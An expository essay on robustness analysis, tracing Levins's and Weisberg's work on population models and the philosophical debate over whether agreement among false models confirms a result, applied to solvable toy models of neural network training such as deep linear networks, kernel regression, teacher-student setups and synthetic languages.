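# Robustness Analysis Across Toy Models of Neural Network Learning

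## What robustness analysis is, and the toy models it compares

Robustness analysis is a method for judging how far to trust a result from a simplified model. A researcher changes the model's assumptions and checks which results stay the same, and these are called robust. A result that disappears probably depended on an assumption that was changed. Ecologists, economists and climate scientists use the method on systems too complicated to describe in full.

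Neural networks are systems of that sort. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. The largest networks have hundreds of billions of weights. Theorists who want to know how training works often study toy models, which simplify the network, the dataset, or both so that a researcher can solve the learning mathematically or control it completely. Every toy model makes assumptions that are false of real networks trained on natural images and text. Yet quite different toy models often produce the same result, and robustness analysis is well suited to judging how much that agreement supports the result.

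### Levins's "independent lies"

The modern discussion starts with the ecologist Richard Levins's *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). Levins argued that a fully faithful model of several interacting, evolving species would require perhaps 100 simultaneous partial differential equations and hundreds of parameters, some of which would each take a lifetime to measure. The equations would be impossible to solve algebraically and too much for the computers of the day. Even if they could be solved, the answer would be a long expression in sums and products of parameters that "would have no meaning for us".

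Biologists therefore simplify, but a simple model mixes assumptions that the biologist believes with assumptions that only make the mathematics manageable, and a result may come from either kind. Levins compared this with reading a map. Everybody knows that neighboring places on the map are neighbors on the ground, that the colors are arbitrary, and that a microscope would show only paper fibers. With a mathematical model, it is often unclear which features represent the world and which come only from how the model was built.

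Levins's remedy was to study one problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify differently. If the models lead to similar results, the modeler has what Levins called a robust theorem. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." According to *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality*, a commentary on Levins, he did not offer the method as a guarantee of truth.

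Levins's own example was the proposition that species in uncertain environments evolve broad niches, meaning they come to tolerate a wide range of conditions. One model had two distinct habitats and a fixed curve for how fitness falls off away from an organism's best conditions. Another had a continuous range of environments and fixed only the area under the curve, not its shape. Both models gave the result, but both solved for the optimal population and left out genetics. He therefore added a model that explicitly included a gene with two variants, which gave the same result.

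He also gave an example of agreement that misled. The logistic equation of population growth is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{r\,x\,(K-x)}{K},$$

where $x$ is the population, $r$ its growth rate and $K$ the number that the environment can support, which may vary. From this equation a modeler can derive that a high growth rate leads to a smaller average population. The same result follows from a quite different model with many predator and prey species and no $K$ at all. Levins traced both derivations to one feature: a high $r$ in these equations speeds up the crash of an overgrown population as well as the growth of a small one, which nobody had intended $r$ to mean. A further term for deaths from outside predators can reverse the result. The two models agreed because they had a flaw in common.

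A little notation makes the logic easier to follow. Let $C$ be the core assumption, which all the models share and which the modeler thinks produces the result. Let $A_1$, $A_2$, $A_3$ and so on be auxiliary assumptions, which are there for convenience and are often false. Let $R$ be the result. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, writes a successful derivation as

$$(C\,A_1 A_2 A_3) \vdash R,$$

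where the sign $\vdash$ means that $R$ follows from what stands on its left. Suppose the modeler swaps $A_1$ for a different assumption $A_1'$ and derives $R$ again. Then $R$ does not need $A_1$. Nothing has changed for $A_2$ and $A_3$, which are still in place, and if $R$ really comes from a false $A_3$, both derivations will succeed and both will mislead. Philosophers still argue over whether a series of such derivations can confirm anything about the world.

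### A worked case: the Volterra principle

The usual teaching example comes from fishing. During the First World War fishing in the Adriatic declined, and fishery statistics showed a shift in favor of predatory fish. When fishing recovered, the balance moved back toward their prey. The mathematician Vito Volterra explained the shift with a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka had found independently. Räz (2017), in *The Volterra Principle Generalized*, writes them with one coefficient per term:

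$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r x - a x y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = b x y - m y.$$

Here $x$ is the number of prey and $y$ the number of predators. Prey multiply at rate $r$, and predators kill them at a rate set by the predation coefficient $a$. Predators multiply by eating prey, with growth coefficient $b$, and die at rate $m$.

To find the equilibrium, set both rates of change to zero. The prey equation becomes $x(r - ay) = 0$ and the predator equation becomes $y(bx - m) = 0$, so with both species present

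$$x^* = \frac{m}{b}, \qquad y^* = \frac{r}{a}.$$

At equilibrium, the number of prey depends only on the coefficients of the predator equation, and the number of predators only on those of the prey equation. A general poison or a fishing fleet that kills both species lowers the prey's growth rate from $r$ to $r - \varepsilon$ and raises the predators' death rate from $m$ to $m + \delta$. The equilibrium moves to $x^* = (m+\delta)/b$ and $y^* = (r-\varepsilon)/a$, so there are more prey and fewer predators. For example, with $r = 1$, $a = 0.1$, $m = 0.5$ and $b = 0.02$, the equilibrium is 25 prey and 10 predators. A poison that shifts both rates by 0.1 moves it to 30 prey and 9 predators.

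The populations in this model cycle around the equilibrium forever, and their averages over a cycle equal the equilibrium values. Dividing the prey equation by $x$ gives $d(\ln x)/dt = r - ay$. Over a complete cycle $\ln x$ returns to where it began, so $r - ay$ averages zero and the average of $y$ is $r/a$. The same step on the predator equation gives an average of $m/b$ for the prey.

In Lehtinen's version of the case, $R$ is the effect of the poison and $C$ is "negative coupling", meaning that more predators slow the growth of the prey and more prey speed the growth of the predators. The auxiliary assumptions are that prey cannot take cover ($A_1$), that crowding does not affect predator growth ($A_2$) and that the poison affects both species proportionally ($A_3$). Later modelers let the prey take cover and still derived $R$.

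Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, tried other changes. If the environment can support only $K$ prey, the growth term becomes $r(1 - x/K)x$ and the equilibrium becomes

$$x^* = \frac{m}{b}, \qquad y^* = \frac{r}{a}\left(1 - \frac{m}{bK}\right).$$

The endless cycles vanish, so they were an artifact of the original equations. The effect of the poison remains, since raising $m$ and lowering $r$ still increases $x^*$ and reduces $y^*$. Weisberg reports that it also remains when there is a limit to how much each predator can eat. He states the finding as a conditional claim that, other things equal, the robust property will follow if the common causal structure is present.

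Weisberg and Reisman (2008), in *The Robust Volterra Principle*, took that common structure to be negative coupling. Räz then proved the principle for a general class of equations that includes Weisberg's models as special cases, but the proof also requires that the growth rate per prey animal not rise as prey become more numerous. If that rate rises steeply, as it plausibly may in a small population, a negatively coupled system can violate the principle. Every model Weisberg had compared met this condition, so comparing them could not reveal that it was needed.

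### Three ways to vary a model

Weisberg and Reisman distinguished three kinds of robustness, according to what the modeler changes. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, give the resulting methods these names:

- *Parameter* robustness analysis changes the numbers in a model, such as $r$ or $a$ above, and leaves the form of the equations alone.
- *Structural* robustness analysis adds, removes or replaces assumptions, as Weisberg did with the limit on prey.
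- *Representational* robustness analysis changes the whole modeling framework. Weisberg and Reisman replaced the differential equations with simulations of individual animals that move and eat by chance, and the Volterra principle held there as well.

All three carry over to neural networks. A network computes an output $f(x;\theta)$ from an input $x$ and its weights $\theta$. Most networks alternate between multiplying by a matrix of weights and applying a simple nonlinear function. Training usually means gradient descent, which repeats the update

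$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t),$$

where the loss $L$ measures the network's error on the training examples and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of each step. A parameter analysis might start the same network from larger and larger weights and check whether it still reaches the same kind of solution. A structural analysis might delete the nonlinear functions between the layers, or add a penalty on large weights, and check whether the network still learns some parts of its task before others. In a representational analysis the theorist could stop describing weights altogether and describe how the function that the network computes changes during training.

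A result matters more when it survives a larger change, but results rarely survive a change of representational framework. Houkes and colleagues suggest that changing the framework may be most useful when a result does not reappear. The modeler then has a reason to look for an unnoticed assumption in the original framework.

### Toy models of neural networks

Of Levins's three complaints about the faithful model, only the last applies to neural networks. Measurement is easy because, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a researcher can record every weight and gradient, and the training rule gives the equations of motion explicitly. Computers can also follow those equations, since training a network amounts to doing so. But the full solution still means nothing to a human reader. Four families of toy models supply something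 more readable.

**Deep linear networks.** Removing the nonlinear functions from a network leaves a product of $L$ weight matrices, with $L$ at least 2:

$$f(x;\theta) = W_L W_{L-1} \cdots W_1\, x.$$

The matrices multiply out to a single matrix, so the network can compute only linear functions of its input and could never learn, for example, to respond when exactly one of two switches is on. But training it is quite different from fitting a single matrix. With one weight per layer, the network is $f = w_2 w_1 x$. If the target slope is $s$ and the loss is $\tfrac12 (s - w_2 w_1)^2$, gradient descent changes $w_1$ in proportion to $w_2(s - w_2 w_1)$. Each weight learns at a speed that depends on the other, so a network that starts with both near zero hardly changes at first, however large its error. If both are exactly zero, the network is at a saddle point, where the weights do not change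 at all even though better weights lie nearby.

Deep linear networks are linear in their inputs but not in their weights. Simon and colleagues list saddle points, abrupt transitions during training and a strong dependence on the starting weights among the behaviors that deep linear networks share with ordinary ones. However, deep linear networks cannot represent nonlinear functions of the data. Solving them exactly usually requires further simplifications, such as infinitely small training steps, inputs with a simplified distribution and carefully chosen starting weights.

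**Linearized networks and kernel regression.** The opposite simplification keeps the nonlinear functions and makes the model linear in its weights. A linearized network is the first-order approximation of a network around its starting weights $\theta_0$:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta) = f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^\top(\theta - \theta_0).$$

Suppose such a network takes one training step on a single example $x'$, whose correct output is $y'$. With squared loss the weights change by $-\eta\,(f_{\text{lin}}(x') - y')\,\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0)$, and the output at any other point $x$ changes by $-\eta\,K(x,x')\,(f_{\text{lin}}(x') - y')$, where

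$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^\top\, \nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0).$$

This function $K$ is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how strongly training on $x'$ changes the output at $x$, so it acts as a similarity score between data points. Kernel regression, a much older technique, fits a function as a weighted sum of fixed similarity scores, $\sum_i c_i K(x, x_i)$, over the training examples $x_i$. With squared loss and small steps, training a linearized network is equivalent to kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel.

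Some networks do behave this way. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced the kernel and proved what happens to it as a network's hidden layers grow infinitely wide. In a finite network, the kernel is random at the start and drifts during training. In the infinite limit, it becomes a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the choice of nonlinear function and the spread of the starting weights, and it stays constant throughout training. Each hidden neuron changes less as width grows, but the neurons' combined change still alters the output. Simon and colleagues also cite evidence that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished language model on a narrower task, comes close to the linearized regime.

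Linearized networks can still represent nonlinear functions of the data, and they keep the influence of the network's architecture, which enters through $K$. They allow accurate predictions of average test error. But they leave out any change in the network's internal features, meaning the responses of its hidden neurons to a given input, so they often overestimate how many examples a network needs. They also lack the saddles and other obstacles of ordinary training, because the loss of a model that is linear in its weights is bowl-shaped.

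**Teacher-student models.** Here one network, the student, learns from labels that another network, the teacher, produces, and the researcher knows the teacher's weights. In an example from Simon and colleagues the teacher is

$$f^*(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{3} a_i^*\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^{*\top} x)$$

and the student is

$$f(x) = \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^\top x), \qquad n = 200.$$

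ReLU is a common nonlinear function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, and the inputs are points in a plane. Teacher-student models can keep the nonlinearity in both the data and the weights. Researchers can also check directly what the student has learned by comparing its weight vectors $w_i$ with the teacher's $w_i^*$. In many of these models, a few summary statistics are enough to describe the whole course of training. However, the data are artificial. The inputs are typically random draws from a bell-curve distribution, and the target is by construction a function that a network can express. The networks are also usually shallow.

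The constant $\alpha$, which multiplies the student's output, determines whether training is rich or lazy. In rich training, which occurs at $\alpha = 0.1$, the student's weight vectors grow and turn until they cluster around the teacher's three directions. In lazy training, which occurs at $\alpha = 30$, they barely move, although the error still falls. With a large multiplier, a tiny shift in the weights produces a large change in the output, so the student fits the labels while its weights stay close to their initial values, and the linearized approximation stays accurate throughout training. With a small multiplier, the weights must move further to fit the labels. The same two regimes appear in infinitely wide networks. Dividing the output by the square root of the width gives lazy training, as in Jacot and colleagues' limit, whereas dividing by the width itself gives rich training, in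 which the hidden features change.

The regime is therefore an auxiliary assumption of any toy model, even when nobody states it. A linearized network is lazy by definition. Deep linear networks and teacher-student models can be in either regime, depending on the starting weights and the output scale. A result that holds in one regime may fail in the other.

**Synthetic languages.** A synthetic language is a set of artificial sequences that a researcher generates from known rules and uses to train a language model, a network that predicts the next symbol in a sequence. The network is often a transformer, the architecture behind current chatbots. Its training loss is the average of

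$$-\log p_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t),$$

which is small when the network gives high probability to the symbol that actually comes next. Consider a language of two symbols in which each symbol repeats the previous one with probability 0.9. No predictor can do better on average than about 0.47 bits per symbol, and one that ignores the previous symbol can do no better than 1 bit. A loss that settles near 0.47 therefore means that the network has learned the rule. Natural text offers no such yardstick, because nobody knows the rules that generate it. Synthetic languages keep the real architecture and the real training objective, and they drop whatever the rules leave out, such as facts about the world and ambiguity of meaning. Exact solutions are seldom available, so the evidence they provide is mostly experimental.

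### Simple networks, simple data

The families simplify different things, and a distinction from the researcher Ziming Liu helps to sort them. In a February 2026 post, *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?*, Liu observes that a physicist's toy model has to explain data that nature supplies, whereas an AI researcher can also design the data. Both the network and the data can be simple or complex, and Liu counts every combination as a toy model except a complex network on complex data, which is mainstream AI.

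Deep linear networks and most teacher-student models pair a simple network with simple data. Synthetic languages pair a complex network with simple data. Liu's example is Zeyuan Zhu's *Physics of LLMs* project, which uses controlled tasks to study the kinds of language models used in practice. Kernel regression is a simple model that theorists can pair with simple data, by assuming idealized inputs, or with complex data, by using real images.

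Liu recommends moving between these combinations by changing one feature at a time. For example, a diffusion model, a type of image generator, behaved oddly on a standard collection of small photographs. A student Liu supervised reproduced the behavior with a small network and points in a plane, but could not tell whether the cause was the same, and the measurement that worked in the toy setup did not carry over. Liu suggested keeping the full image generator and shrinking the data to ten pictures, one per category. If the behavior had persisted after that change, the complexity of the photographs could not have been its source.

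Deep linear networks and linearized networks, which Simon and colleagues call the two main workhorses among solvable models, make an unusually good pair for robustness analysis because each captures a nonlinearity that the other omits. Deep linear networks are nonlinear only in the weights, and linearized networks only in the data. Solvable models with both kinds of nonlinearity exist only as special cases, without a general framework. But the two models are less independent than they look, because the standard solutions for both assume very small training steps and usually squared loss. Practitioners train language models with large, noisy steps and a different loss, so either assumption could be a shared flaw in Levins's sense. Some families of toy models also overlap mathematically, which would make their agreement less surprising.

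### Solvable models as evidence for a theory

Simon and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging, and they count the growing number of solvable toy models as one of five lines of evidence for it. The other four are informative limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, progress in understanding training settings like the learning rate, and behavior that recurs across architectures and datasets. They compare solvable models to the hydrogen atom and the harmonic oscillator, which gave physicists intuitions that carried over to far more complicated systems. They reason about recurring behavior much as Levins did, suggesting that when many different systems do the same thing, there may be a simple explanation.

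Physicists can estimate how much an idealization distorts a result because they can check it against a well-confirmed background theory. On Weisberg's account, robustness analysis is for sciences that lack such a theory. Deep learning has exact equations for each training step but no general theory of where the steps lead, so in this respect it resembles population biology more than physics. *Position* (2026), a paper on how machine learning research should proceed, says that work on the science of deep learning often relies on stylized models and limits that are far from the most advanced systems.

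Several toy models may agree because they all capture something that real networks share, or because they all make the same convenient but false assumption, as Levins's two population models did. For each case of agreement, which explanation is correct, and what kind of evidence could tell the two apart?

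## Whether agreement between false models can confirm anything

When several different models give the same result, the truth of the result would explain their agreement, but philosophers of science disagree about whether to accept that explanation. Most of them state the question in terms of probability. Evidence confirms a hypothesis *incrementally* if it makes the hypothesis more probable, even slightly, and *absolutely* if the hypothesis ends up with a high probability. Critics often attack the idea that agreement makes a result highly probable, while many defenders claim only that agreement makes it more probable.

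### Agreement without new evidence

In a 1993 critique of Levins, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober argued, as Lehtinen summarizes it, that deriving a result in several ways does not produce any new evidence. Suppose an observation $E$ supports a result $R$ because $E$ is more likely if $R$ is true. A second derivation of $R$ does not change how likely $E$ is if $R$ is true, so $E$ supports $R$ as much as before. For example, a measurement on a large language model does not become better evidence for a pattern when a new toy model reproduces the pattern. Lehtinen accepts this argument when the evidence bears directly on $R$.

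Orzack and Sober also objected to Levins's word "independent", and Schupbach (2018) explains why in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*. Levins's models share a biological assumption, so learning that one of them gives $R$ is a reason to expect $R$ from the next. Their agreement may reflect only what they share. The models are not logically independent either. When one model assumes that animals mate at random and another assumes that like mates with like, the second must be false if the first is true.

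Theorists who study toy models of neural networks know that all their models are false, so they cannot conclude that a result is true just because every model implies it. They could if they knew that at least one of the models was true, because everything that follows from a true model is true.

Orzack and Sober objected that robustness analysis is a non-empirical kind of confirmation that works only in unusual circumstances. Weisberg responded by redefining its result as the conditional theorem "other things equal, if $C$ then $R$", together with the conditions that break the link between $C$ and $R$. In *The epistemic value of independent lies*, Harris (2021) writes that Weisberg held that this procedure identifies robust theorems without confirming them, and that their support comes from "low-level confirmation", meaning the grounds scientists already have for using a mathematical framework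 to model phenomena of that kind.

Harris finds the notion of low-level confirmation unclear. For neural networks, part of this confirmation is unusually secure because researchers know the training rule exactly. But their grounds for trusting that rule do not extend to a toy model's assumptions of infinite width or no nonlinear functions.

Weisberg also wrote that if a sufficiently varied set of models shares $C$, the real phenomenon very likely has a causal structure corresponding to $C$. Much of the later debate is about what "sufficiently varied" means.

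### What a shared flaw does to the arithmetic

The simplest answer is that the models should fail independently. The philosopher William Wimsatt showed in 1981 that if each of $n$ methods misleads with probability $p_0$, and they fail independently, the probability that all of them mislead is $p_0^n$, which shrinks with every method added. Thompson (2026), in *William Wimsatt, Donald Campbell, and the Idea of Robustness*, stresses that Wimsatt regarded robustness as a fallible heuristic for reasoners with limited knowledge.

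A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on independent failure. Suppose that a model always gives $R$ when $R$ is true of the world, and gives $R$ wrongly 30% of the time when $R$ is false. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly agreement favors $R$:

$$\Lambda_n = \frac{P(\text{all } n \text{ models give } R \mid R \text{ is true})}{P(\text{all } n \text{ models give } R \mid R \text{ is false})}.$$

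Multiplying the odds on $R$ before the comparison by $\Lambda_n$ gives the odds afterward. If the models fail independently, $\Lambda_n = 1/0.3^n$.

Now suppose that, with probability 0.2, the models have a shared flaw that makes all of them give $R$ whether or not it is true. With the remaining probability of 0.8, they fail independently as before. Then

$$\Lambda_n = \frac{1}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.3^n}.$$

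The table starts from even odds, which means a belief of 50% in $R$.

| Agreeing models | Ratio, independent failures | Belief in $R$ | Ratio, possible shared flaw | Belief in $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 77% | 2.3 | 69% |
| 2 | 11 | 92% | 3.7 | 79% |
| 3 | 37 | 97% | 4.5 | 82% |
| Any number | no limit | approaches 100% | never above 5 | never above 83% |

The possible flaw also raises a single model's error rate from 30% to 44%, which is why the columns already differ in the first row. The ratio can never exceed $1/0.2 = 5$, because adding models shrinks only the term $0.8 \times 0.3^n$ and leaves the 0.2 unchanged. The higher error rate alone would not create this cap, since three models that each erred 44% of the time, independently, would give a ratio of about 12.

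A fourth model of the same kind would raise the ratio only from 4.5 to 4.8. Suppose instead that the fourth model lacks the suspect assumption and errs independently 30% of the time. If it also gives $R$, the ratio rises to 15 and belief in $R$ to 94%. So one model without the suspect assumption raises belief in $R$ more here than any number of further models with it would.

In practice nobody knows the probability of a shared flaw, so a modeler has to judge it from the models' assumptions. The calculation also assumes that models give $R$ whenever $R$ is true. If a group of false models would give $R$ just as often when $R$ was false, the likelihood ratio would be 1 however many of them agreed. Defenders of robustness analysis therefore need a reason to think that results in false models are connected to what is true of the world.

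### Removing dependence on particular falsehoods

Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni offered such a reason in a 2010 paper on economic models, which Harris reconstructs. They divided a model's assumptions into three kinds. Substantial assumptions, which correspond to $C$, describe the causal mechanism that interests the modeler. Galilean assumptions leave out a factor that may really be present, such as a limit on the prey's food. Tractability assumptions only make the mathematics manageable, for example by fixing a formula for how fast predators catch prey.

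If a result vanishes when the modeler adds a limit on food, they have learned about another causal factor. If it vanishes when they swap one convenient formula for another, the result was probably an artifact of the formula. Kuorikoski and colleagues therefore kept the substantial and Galilean assumptions fixed and varied only the tractability assumptions. This distinction is hard to draw for neural networks. For example, assuming infinitely small training steps makes the equations easier to solve but also leaves out any real effect of large steps.

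They argued that a modeler usually has no reason to think that two tractability assumptions cause the same error. So, given that $R$ is correct, whether $R$ follows from $C$ with one such assumption should be roughly independent of whether it follows from $C$ with another. If it is, each further derivation of $R$ from $C$ with a different tractability assumption should raise the modeler's confidence that $R$ depends on $C$ and not on those assumptions.

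Harris replies with a comparison to bathroom scales. If several scales from different manufacturers all show that Harris weighs 300 pounds, it would be a remarkable coincidence for all of them to be wrong in the same way. If Harris does weigh 300 pounds, their agreement is no coincidence, because the weight causes the readings. No similar causal process connects the world to a mathematical model's output. So even if $R$ is true, it remains surprising that several models with different false assumptions all give $R$, unless the modeler can explain why these models would get this matter right.

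Harris also objects that "$R$ depends on $C$" can mean two things. It can be a claim about a class of models, which derivations can support, or a claim about the actual world. Inferring the second from the first without further argument assumes what the defender had to show.

Kuorikoski and colleagues based their argument on a proof by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, who assumed that unreliable instruments give random readings. Bovens and Hartmann warned that the proof does not cover instruments that accurately measure the wrong thing, because such instruments also agree with one another. Models with a shared flaw behave like those instruments, so the proof does not cover them either.

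Harris's main objection is that the independence condition cannot hold. A modeler who knows $R$ is true but has no idea what causes it has no strong reason to expect either of two models to give $R$. If the first model, which contains $C$, gives $R$, the modeler then has a reason to expect $R$ from the second, because it contains $C$ too. The two outcomes are therefore dependent even if the models share no false assumptions. Schupbach had pointed to another source of dependence. Models usually share many unrealistic assumptions, so learning that one model misleads should increase the suspicion that the others do.

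Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova had criticized the same defense in 2011. They doubted that real families of models are independent in the required way and argued that some idealizations always remain after the modeler has varied the rest. In their view, robustness analysis helps scientists discover hypotheses but not justify them.

Defenders have since given up the independence condition. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* calls Harris's criticism cogent but denies that an incremental gain depends on the condition. High absolute confidence, however, requires showing that the result does not depend on any of the false assumptions. The calculation above supports this distinction. When a shared flaw is possible, a second model still raises the ratio from 2.3 to 3.7, but no number of models can raise it above 5.

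### Ruling out rival explanations one by one

Schupbach proposed a different account of variety. His main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving about in water. He first suspected that the cause was peculiar to that plant's pollen, but other plants' pollen moved too. He then ruled out a vital force in living matter by showing that powdered minerals also moved. Others varied the liquid, the container and the lighting. The physicist Jean Perrin later cited these experiments as support for Einstein's explanation that invisible movements within the liquid push the particles.

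Most of Brown's experiments were nearly identical, so they were far from independent. Each was useful because it differed from the earlier ones in the one respect that mattered to a rival explanation. Schupbach generalizes this by proposing that a new way of obtaining $R$ adds variety if the favored hypothesis $H$ strongly explains getting $R$ that way, while some surviving rival $H'$ strongly explains *not* getting it.

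He makes the idea precise with a measure of how well a hypothesis $H$ explains a fact $E$:

$$\varepsilon(E,H) = \frac{P(H\mid E) - P(H\mid \neg E)}{P(H\mid E) + P(H\mid \neg E)}.$$

The measure runs from $-1$ to $1$ and is high when $H$ makes $E$ much less surprising. Let $E$ now stand for all the earlier findings of $R$, and let $R_n$ be the next one. Schupbach requires that $H$ and $H'$ both explain $E$ to some degree, that they compete as explanations, and that, given $E$, $H$ explains $R_n$ and $H'$ explains its absence almost perfectly. It follows that

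$$P(R_n \mid H, E) \approx 1 \quad\text{and}\quad P(R_n \mid H', E) \approx 0.$$

If $R_n$ then occurs, $H'$ is effectively ruled out. Schupbach proves that $H$ becomes more probable when $H$ and $H'$ exclude each other. The increase is larger if $H'$ was initially plausible and fitted the earlier findings well.

Suppose that after the earlier findings $H$ has probability 0.5, $H'$ has 0.3, and a "catch-all" covering every other explanation has 0.2. A new finding of $R$ eliminates $H'$, while $H$ and the catch-all both predicted it with certainty. The probability of $H$ rises to $0.5/0.7$, or about 0.71, and that of the catch-all rises to about 0.29. A shared flaw that nobody has thought of belongs to the catch-all, so eliminating a different rival makes the flaw more probable too. Its probability falls only when someone builds a model without the flaw and still finds $R$.

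Schupbach maintains that all this applies equally to models. One rival explanation for the Volterra principle was that the original model gave prey no cover. If that were right, the result should have vanished in later models that let prey hide, but it did not.

Lehtinen objects that the account covers only trivial cases, because a modeler who is nearly certain that $R$ will survive the removal of an assumption already believes that the assumption is irrelevant and learns almost nothing. Whether this objection succeeds depends on what $H$ says. If $H$ says that $C$ is enough to produce $R$ whatever the auxiliary assumptions are, then even a modeler who doubts $H$ should be nearly certain that the next derivation would succeed if $H$ were true. If $H$ says only that $C$ plays a part, the next derivation could easily fail even if $H$ is true, and Schupbach's condition does not hold.

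### Facts about the world and facts about models

*Robustness Reexamined* (Harris 2025) raises a more basic difficulty. Invisible movements in a liquid can explain why Brown saw particles move, because both belong to the actual world. But if several epidemic models all imply that an intervention will eradicate a disease, the fact that it will do so in reality cannot by itself explain what happens inside the models, in what Harris calls "model land". The hypothesis $H$ that the modeler wants to confirm must therefore include both that the intervention works in reality and that the models are adequate for finding this out, for reasons other than luck. Similarly, a person reading a scale assumes that the reading reflects both their weight and a working scale.

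Harris argues that this larger hypothesis faces a problem when the models make incompatible assumptions. The example, from the philosopher Eric Winsberg, is of two climate models that represent clouds in incompatible ways. Both imply that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would eventually warm the Earth by more than 2 °C.

Harris considers a scientist who thinks that at most one of the cloud schemes can be adequate, except by luck. For this scientist, $H$, which says that both models are adequate, has probability zero. If the scientist instead thinks that the difference between the schemes does not matter, then both models were bound to give the same answer, and no rival hypothesis predicts that the second model will disagree. Harris argues that Schupbach's account also fails for a scientist who is undecided between these views, because its conditions cannot hold on either one.

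That last step is doubtful. An undecided scientist gives some probability to the view that the cloud scheme is irrelevant and some to the view that the first scheme produced the result. The scientist expects the second model to agree if the cloud scheme is irrelevant, and to disagree if the first scheme produced the result. The new run can therefore discriminate between the two views, as Schupbach's account requires. Harris acknowledges that such uncertainty is common in practice.

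Harris does not conclude that agreement is worthless. Suppose a detective knows that exactly one person in a room witnessed a murder, that everyone else can only guess or lie, and that nobody has colluded. As more people name the same suspect, it becomes more likely that the witness is among them. The detective grows more confident without a single explanation for the agreement. Similarly, agreement among many models might matter because at least one of them is probably adequate. This works only if the modeler has some idea of which models could be adequate and whether the collection covers them well. Twenty toy models that all assume very small training steps would be a poor collection if step size mattered.

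Another philosopher, Corey Dethier, denies that agreement among models differs in kind from agreement among experiments. According to Thompson, Dethier argues that scientists should treat model results as evidence for or against a hypothesis, because otherwise they would have to deny that many beliefs based on models have any justification. Once model results count as evidence, the ordinary rules of confirmation apply to them, and varied models support a hypothesis for the same reason that varied experiments do.

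Dethier's argument does not imply that every model counts as evidence. A toy model whose output is unrelated to whether $R$ is true has a likelihood ratio of 1, as a broken instrument does. On his view, the modeler still has to judge how reliable the models are and how likely they are to fail together, which are the two inputs to the calculation above.

Casini and Landes (2022), in *Confirmation by Robustness Analysis*, also argue that robustness can confirm, using a Bayesian analysis and a case from macroeconomics. But they find circumstances in which robustness analysis weakens confirmation.

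### Learning what already follows

A recent objection comes from Brian McLoone, writing with Orzack and Sober in 2025. According to Lehtinen, they argue that existing accounts treat the discovery of a derivation as evidence, although a valid derivation is a tautology, a statement true by logic alone. Standard probability theory assigns every tautology $T$ a probability of 1. Learning $T$ therefore changes nothing:

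$$P(H \mid T) = \frac{P(H \text{ and } T)}{P(T)} = P(H).$$

An ideal reasoner would already know everything that follows from every set of assumptions, so it could not learn anything from a first or second derivation of $R$.

Lehtinen agrees that ideal reasoners have nothing to learn from robustness. But real modelers do not know in advance what follows from their assumptions, and finding out can reasonably change their minds. McLoone, Orzack and Sober invited an approach that departs from standard probability theory, and Lehtinen offers one, consisting of two rules about a modeler's confidence that some component $X$ of a model is needed to derive $R$.

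- **The confirmation rule.** If someone derives $R$ from a set of assumptions that includes $X$, and nobody has derived $R$ from that same set before, the modeler should become more confident that $R$ depends on $X$.
- **The disconfirmation rule.** If someone derives $R$ from a set of assumptions that leaves $X$ out, the modeler should become less confident that $R$ depends on $X$. If $X$ belongs to the family of models under comparison, that confidence should fall to zero.

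Suppose a modeler derives $R$ from $C$, $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$. By the confirmation rule, the modeler becomes more confident that each of the four matters. The modeler then replaces $A_1$ with a different assumption and derives $R$ again. The modeler now eliminates $A_1$ by the disconfirmation rule and becomes more confident in $C$ a second time by the confirmation rule.

It also raises confidence in $A_2$ and $A_3$ again, because they were still present. The rules therefore do not distinguish a core assumption from a shared flaw until someone derives $R$ without the flaw. Lehtinen accepts this consequence.

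The disconfirmation rule also answers the complaint that the confirmation rule alone would make irrelevant assumptions seem relevant. For example, a modeler could add the assumption that the moon is made of green cheese to any derivation of $R$, and $R$ would still follow. But $R$ also follows without that assumption, so the disconfirmation rule removes it.

Lehtinen adds two conditions. No single component can be known to imply $R$ on its own, and the new derivation must drop at least one assumption that the modeler seriously thought might matter. A modeler therefore gains most from removing the assumptions that seem most likely to have produced the result, and each successive derivation usually adds less than the one before.

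The disconfirmation rule has a limit. The economist Thomas Schelling's model produces segregated neighborhoods from people's mild preference for neighbors of their own race. The model leaves out institutional racism, but this does not show that institutional racism had no part in segregating real cities, since both causes may be at work. Similarly, a toy network that reproduces a behavior without some component of real networks shows that the behavior *can* arise without that component, but it does not show that the component plays no part in real networks.

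Lehtinen gives parallel rules for experiments, except that repeating an experiment can add something because the outcome may differ, while deriving $R$ again from the same assumptions adds nothing. An experimental result is also empirical evidence. Both kinds of robustness occur in research on toy models. A theorem about deep linear networks is a derivation, and training a transformer on a synthetic language is an experiment. Repeating that training from different random starting weights can be informative, although the evidence is directly about the small network.

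### Indirect confirmation

Lehtinen's rules are about what follows from what, so they do not alone make any claim about the world more probable. Lehtinen accepts Orzack and Sober's description and calls this non-empirical confirmation. He relies on indirect confirmation to connect it with observation. Suppose that $R$ has empirical support, and that the same models give a second result $R_M$ nobody has been able to check. If both results depend on $C$, evidence for $R$ supports $C$, and $C$ supports $R_M$.

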